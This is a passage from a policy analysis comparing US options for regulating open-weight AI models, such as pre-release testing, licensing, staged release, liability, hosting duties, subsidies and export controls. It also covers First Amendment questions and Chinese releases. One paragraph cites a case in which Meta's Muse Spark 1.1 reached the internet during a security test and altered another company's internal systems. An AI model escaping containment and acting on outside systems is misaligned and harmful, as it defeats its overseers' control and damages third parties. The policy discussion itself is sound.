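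The midterms help explain the timing of the bills and perhaps their treatment of state laws. In October Hashim and Irwin reported that Democrats were making a wide range of AI proposals as they prepared to take control of Congress. Some also feared that Republicans would push through their own bill before the new members arrived. After winning, Democrats had less need to give up state laws in exchange for Republican votes, and 16 days after the election Trahan outlined a FRONTIER Act that would let states go further than the federal minimum.

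The election is a less convincing explanation for the bills' main ideas, because Schiff's essay, Beyer's push and the Senate draft all came before it. Support for state laws also did not follow party lines exactly, since Maloy, a Republican, wanted to leave room for Utah's own safeguards.

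## The policy options for open-weight releases compared

The bills in Congress would apply mainly before a developer releases a model. Governments can also act when the weights are released or after people have downloaded them, or they can regulate the computers and laboratories an attacker would need. Many of these options work much better on American companies than on Chinese ones.

Suppose a Chinese company announces an open-weight model on March 1 and promises to publish the weights on March 15. The model builds working browser attacks twice as often as GLM-5.3, until then the best hacking model that anyone could download. Now suppose an American company announces the same model on the same schedule.

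### Before release: testing, thresholds and licences

A government could make developers test models the way OpenAI tested gpt-oss, with the refusals removed. The main argument for requiring this before release is that developers can't undo a release if the results are bad. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues against both a ban on open weights and the White House's exemption for them. One of its examples is Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model that reached the internet during a security test because the testing company had misconfigured the system. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and the article argues that this doesn't justify testing that version less rigorously.

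The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* defends the exemption, arguing that recent breaches involving closed models call for better containment by their developers but don't justify sending every downloadable model through "a federal review queue". Such a queue would be pointless for most models. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by mid-2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, and very few of them are close to the best.

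A capability threshold would exclude nearly all of these models, and even some defenders of open weights accept rules for the rest. The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026), for example, asked a Senate committee in July for narrowly tailored safeguards on advanced models that pose national security risks.

Drafters still have to decide what the threshold measures. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes compulsory review of advanced models, defined by training volume and capability. Training volume is easy to count, but it would hardly have distinguished GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2, which had the same original training but scored less than half as high on ExploitBench. Regulators could therefore reasonably use training volume to choose which models to test, but it is a poor basis for deciding which releases to block.

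Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models. They would judge each release by the circumstances at the time, so a model that is too dangerous to publish in March might be acceptable a year later, once defenders have fixed the flaws it can exploit.

In the example, two weeks is too little time for a thorough review. The White House framework gives government testers 30 days of early access to closed models, Forkast reported. If the same period applied to open weights, the American company would have to hand over its model by February 13 or postpone the release. American testers could not demand anything from the Chinese company. If the Chinese company sold access to its model from March 1, the testers could test the version with its refusals intact, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3 before its weights came out, but they would have to wait until March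 15 to test a stripped copy.

Licensing goes further by requiring developers to get permission to publish. It makes most sense for open weights, because officials can't correct a mistaken approval. But critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, say closer scrutiny of open weights could amount to regulatory capture, with safety rules entrenching the largest companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) argues that Anthropic opposes a ban in name while seeking to ban everything that makes open models good.

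Anthropic's Dario Amodei has replied that open-weight models without dangerous abilities are "a public good", and that sufficiently powerful models need safety testing whether they are open or closed, SiliconANGLE reported. Techdirt's complaint is fair only for models with strong hacking ability. As with SB 1047 and the SAFE AI Act, a licence that required lasting safeguards would amount to a ban on those models, but not on the thousands of weaker models that businesses and researchers use.

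The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a milder arrangement in which CAISI would have to evaluate every advanced model before release but could not block any. A developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the strength of the requirement would depend on CAISI's staffing. Liability for severe harm would be the backstop. The analysis also suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five leading developers.

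Under licensing, officials could delay the American model's release well past March 15. Under the milder arrangement, the company could publish on time even after a bad result, but it would have trouble claiming in court later that it had not known. The Chinese company would publish on March 15 in either case.

### At release: delay and early access for defenders

A developer can also release a model in stages, letting defenders use it first and publishing the weights last. According to SmarterX, Thinking Machines proposes moving from a monitored service to full release, widening access only when the evidence supports it. Özcan and colleagues suggest that the weights of the most dangerous models might only ever go to verified users with approved purposes, much as some medical databases are open only to approved researchers.

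The value of a head start depends on how quickly people install fixes. Suppose defenders find the flaws and software companies issue fixes on the first day of the delay. Suppose also that half of the remaining unprotected machines get the fix every *h* days, and that the public gets the weights after *d* days. Then, averaged over all machines:

days exposed after release = 1.44 × h × 0.5^(d/h)

| Half of the remaining machines get the fix every | No delay | Two-week delay | Three-month delay |
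|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 43 days | 31 days | 5 days |
| 7 days | 10 days | 2.5 days | Almost none |

With slow patching, a two-week delay reduces exposure by about a quarter. Patching about four times as fast reduces it by about three-quarters with no delay, and doing both reduces it by 94%. These figures are optimistic, because defenders will not find every flaw on the first day. A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, and they may be able to exploit it with an older model.

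Early access also creates problems. Someone has to decide who counts as a defender, and large companies are the easiest to vet. The weights may leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA did within days of going to approved researchers. A developer can avoid most of the leak risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting defenders use the model as a monitored service. This would also make it easier to admit small hospitals and volunteer programmers, because the developer could cut off anyone who abused their access.

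Congress could require the American company to give defenders three months before release. The Chinese company might voluntarily offer a short delay, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, but it would choose the partners and could easily leave out an American bank.

### After release: hosting sites, liability and purchasing

After a model's weights are public, a government can still regulate the companies that distribute and run it. It could require hosting sites to take down copies altered for crime, and require cloud companies to check who rents their largest servers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Rented servers are a plausible chokepoint for a model as large as GLM-5.3, which is too big to run on a home computer.

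Hosting duties would not stop a skilled attacker, who can get the file from a foreign site or a file-sharing network, and they could hurt people who use altered models lawfully. Sites would also struggle to apply a general ban. They can automatically block exact copies of a known file, but changing a single weight produces a different file that the block would miss.

A narrower duty would avoid some of these problems. It could require a site to act when the uploader advertises a copy for criminal use, or when an official tester reports that a copy is dangerous. That would leave most altered models alone and still make the worst ones harder for a casual user to find. The duty would also apply equally to the American and the Chinese model, which is an advantage over licensing.

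Liability affects the developer's decision to publish. If victims could sue, the American company would have a strong reason to test a stripped copy before March 15 and to delay the release if the result was bad. The objection, as with the SAFE AI Act, is that even a few lawsuits could end open publishing. Lawmakers could address this by making developers liable only if they skipped reasonable tests or ignored the results. A university that published a harmless model would then have little to fear. An American court could rule against the Chinese company too, but victims would have trouble collecting damages unless the company had property in the United States.

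Governments can also refuse to buy or use certain models, as the Department of Homeland Security did with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. This can protect the agencies themselves, but it does not stop criminals from using the models, nor is it meant to. Agencies and perhaps their contractors would have to avoid DeepSeek's models, while anyone else could still download them.

Broader restrictions would have greater drawbacks. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares them to the high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it blames for higher prices, less choice and less innovation at home while Chinese cars took over markets elsewhere. The comparison is useful for foreign markets, where the United States can't keep Chinese models out, but it fits purchasing limits poorly because private companies could still use any model they liked.

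### Paying for better open models

Many supporters of open weights would rather the government increase the supply of American models than impose restrictions. Thirty-two companies and industry groups published a letter on July 24 urging policymakers to support open weights, as Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported. They cited benefits for cost, privacy and independence, and argued that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models creates single points of failure. If thousands of hospitals relied on the same hosted model, for example, one breach or outage could affect them all.

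In the copy of the letter published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories call the risks "real and distinct" and acknowledge that people can't easily trace or reverse modified versions. They respond that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Nvidia, Microsoft and several other signatories sell chips, cloud services or hosting, so they profit when more people run models themselves. OpenAI, which sells closed models, also signed.

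The Business Software Alliance's December 2 appeal, which Dille reported, is based on the same economic argument. It is among the best supported arguments in the debate, with backing from both AISI's cost comparisons and the House committees' inquiry. Lawmakers can accept it and still want to test the few models that could do serious harm.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make an advance market commitment. The government would publish performance and safety criteria and promise to pay American developers whose open-weight models met them. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. Hedlin thinks the commitment would have to reach tens of billions of dollars, because investors are reluctant to fund models that developers give away.

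Hedlin also wants agencies that benefit from customised, self-hosted models to prefer secure American ones. Leading closed developers could sell American open-weight developers the right to train on their models' answers. This would make distillation a paid service rather than a form of theft, and the contract could require the buyer to test the resulting model for dangerous abilities.

Hedlin argues for public funding partly on safety grounds. The United States has an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity and many safety researchers, so it may be better placed than other countries to develop open models without dangerous abilities. If it stopped developing open models, people abroad would keep using Chinese ones.

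But the government would need safety criteria that developers could meet. Filtering training data works much better for biology than for hacking, so the government might pay for models that are safer in biology but just as useful to hackers. Because it would pay only on delivery, it could at least set a strict standard without losing money if nobody met it. The American model in the example would probably fail such a standard, and its developer would have to weigh the payment against publishing on March 15.

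The Manhattan Institute would use a legal concession instead of cash. Leading American developers have asked Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. At present, company lawyers often can't tell researchers whether they may contact their counterparts at a competitor, as Just Security explained. Under the institute's proposal, a developer that claimed the protection would have to meet two conditions:

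1. It would commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule.
2. Each version would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release.

The protection covers cooperation between competitors, and developers would still be responsible for harm their models caused. The schedule addresses a weakness of American open releases, which have been voluntary and irregular, so businesses cannot plan around them. Because the weights would be public, cloud companies could compete to run the models, pushing prices down toward the cost of computing.

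The schedule would be hard to set. AISI estimated in July that the leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, so if developers published each model a year after its closed release, equally capable open-weight models would already be online. The American release would add little danger, but it would attract few customers who wanted the most capable model. If developers published after three months, their models would compete much better, but new hacking abilities would be online one to four months sooner.

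A shorter schedule therefore depends heavily on the independent evaluation. A developer that kept its antitrust protection even when its models failed would have little reason to make them safe enough to publish, but one that stood to lose it would have a reason to look for a lenient evaluator. Having the government choose the evaluator would help prevent that. If the American company had joined the scheme, its model would have to pass before March 15. The scheme would affect the Chinese company only by giving it more competition.

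Congress has also considered a cheaper way to help, a bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The bill advanced in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### Making attacks harder

A government can also prepare the likely targets of attacks, on the assumption that dangerous models will become available. The most useful step against hacking is to install security fixes faster. Governments could set deadlines for power companies and hospitals to install them, pay for the maintenance of widely used free software, and require manufacturers to update their products automatically. These measures protect people against jailbroken closed models and human hackers as well as stripped models.

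It is also slow and expensive. Some hospital equipment can't be updated without a new safety check, and a rushed fix can break a working system. Most of this work also has to happen before an attack, when it is hard to persuade anyone to pay for it. These are reasons to start early and protect the most important systems first. In the example, two weeks' notice would help an organisation that can already install fixes within days, whichever country the model came from.

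Screening orders for synthetic DNA works similarly against biological attacks. A supplier checks the customer and compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms. An attacker who has a plan from a stripped model still has to get the material. Screening blocks the easiest route, though an attacker could turn to a careless foreign supplier or a laboratory machine that makes DNA. Lawmakers could extend screening to the machines. Screening would not help with either release in the example unless the model was also good at biology.

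Özcan and colleagues recommend that specialists in each field lead this work, in partnership with AI testing institutes. The body that enforces the chemical weapons ban already has a scientific board that studies new technologies, and NATO has a centre for cyber defence. Specialists at these organisations could tell testers which abilities to look for, and testers could warn them early when a model acquires one.

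### Are weights speech?

An American law restricting the publication of weights would almost certainly face a court challenge. The First Amendment protects speech from government restriction, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. According to Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026), it was still unclear in October whether these protections apply to weights.

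The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged export rules that restricted the publication of his encryption program. A federal appeals court agreed in 1999 that source code could be protected speech, though it later withdrew the opinion. In February 2026 another appeals court ruled on designs for 3D-printed guns. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the court accepted that code could be protected but found that the company distributing the designs had not shown that its code was expressive.

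The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in Lawfare in April 2024 that weights differ from source code because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights function only as instructions for a machine. Another writer in Lawfare argued that language models are models of human expression and so have a claim to be "pure speech". A restriction would then face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and use the narrowest means available.

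Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for the file itself, since nobody can read billions of numbers as a message. But courts may not need to settle the question. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a limit on transferring dangerous weights concerns what they do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld similar limits even on source code. By this reasoning, a rule based on measured hacking ability would be fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge, and much less vulnerable than a rule based on what a model expresses, such as one addressing the House chairmen's complaint that models repeat Communist Party narratives.

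Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship in 1965, including a prompt decision, quick access to a court, and a burden on the censor to justify a refusal. A short deadline for AI models would make adequate staffing even more important, because testers who ran out of time could not justify blocking a release.

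The American company could challenge a refusal to let it publish on March 15. The Chinese company would have no First Amendment rights for what it does abroad, but an American website ordered to remove the Chinese company's model could challenge the order in court.

### Rules that stop at the border

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where American officials can't license a release or demand a test. Export controls don't solve this problem. The Biden administration's January 2025 controls on the weights of some advanced models excluded weights that developers had already published, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. A writer in Just Security argued that controls on open models wouldn't fully contain them anyway, and that each model's risk should determine how its developer releases it.

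In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to closed models, telling Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, Khawam writes, so it switched the models off for everyone. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model that businesses anywhere could download and run, Lawfare reported. Z.ai must have planned the release well before the American order, but it gave foreign customers who had just lost access to Claude a model they could download and the US government couldn't switch off.

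American officials have discussed stronger measures. In 2025, the Commerce Department considered blocking access to Chinese companies' models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026), and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since said that the White House could sanction the companies. Sanctions might persuade a company to delay a release if it wants American customers or technology. They would be much less useful after March 15, when the weights would already be on other people's computers.

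The Chinese government has more direct power over its own developers. On October 16 two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

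China's draft controls on large models would exempt some digital services. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes this as a line between transferring technology and providing access. The American order in June, by contrast, treated access to a hosted model as an export. Publishing weights looks more like transferring technology than providing access, since foreigners get the model itself.

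If the Chinese model in the example used a restricted technology, its developer might need a licence before March 15. Beijing might also learn of the planned release early, because companies have had to register some transfers in advance since October 16. The draft would let Beijing delay the release but give it little reason to, because the reported bans concern sensitive data and state systems, and hacking ability is not among their criteria.

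An agreement between the American and Chinese governments could provide the reason. Hedlin argues that an agreement would be easier to reach if both countries had advanced open-weight models, because each side would give up something comparable. Otherwise China could see an American proposal as an attempt to hold back its industry. Both governments also have banks and power grids to protect from a hacking model that anyone can download. But an agreement would take far longer than two weeks to negotiate, so it could help only with later releases.

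### What each option would change

| Option | Chinese developer | American developer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with safeguards removed | Possible only after March 15, unless the company cooperates | Results before release, if testers get the model early enough |
| Capability threshold | A warning to defenders | Stricter conditions for release |
| Licensing | No effect on publication | Officials could delay or refuse the release |
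| Delay and early access for defenders | Only if the company agrees, with partners it chooses | The law could require several months |
| Duties on hosting sites and cloud companies | Fewer casual downloads, and more checks on rented servers | The same |
| Liability | Little effect without American property | A strong reason to test, and perhaps not to publish |
| Limits on government purchase | Agencies avoid the model, but attackers can use it | No effect |
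| Advance market commitment | More American competition over time | No payment if the model fails the safety criteria |
| Antitrust safe harbor | More American competition over time | An independent evaluation before release, if the company has joined |
| China's export controls | Possible registration or licensing before release | No effect |
| Faster patching | Fewer machines open to attack | The same |
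| DNA screening | No effect on hacking | No effect on hacking |
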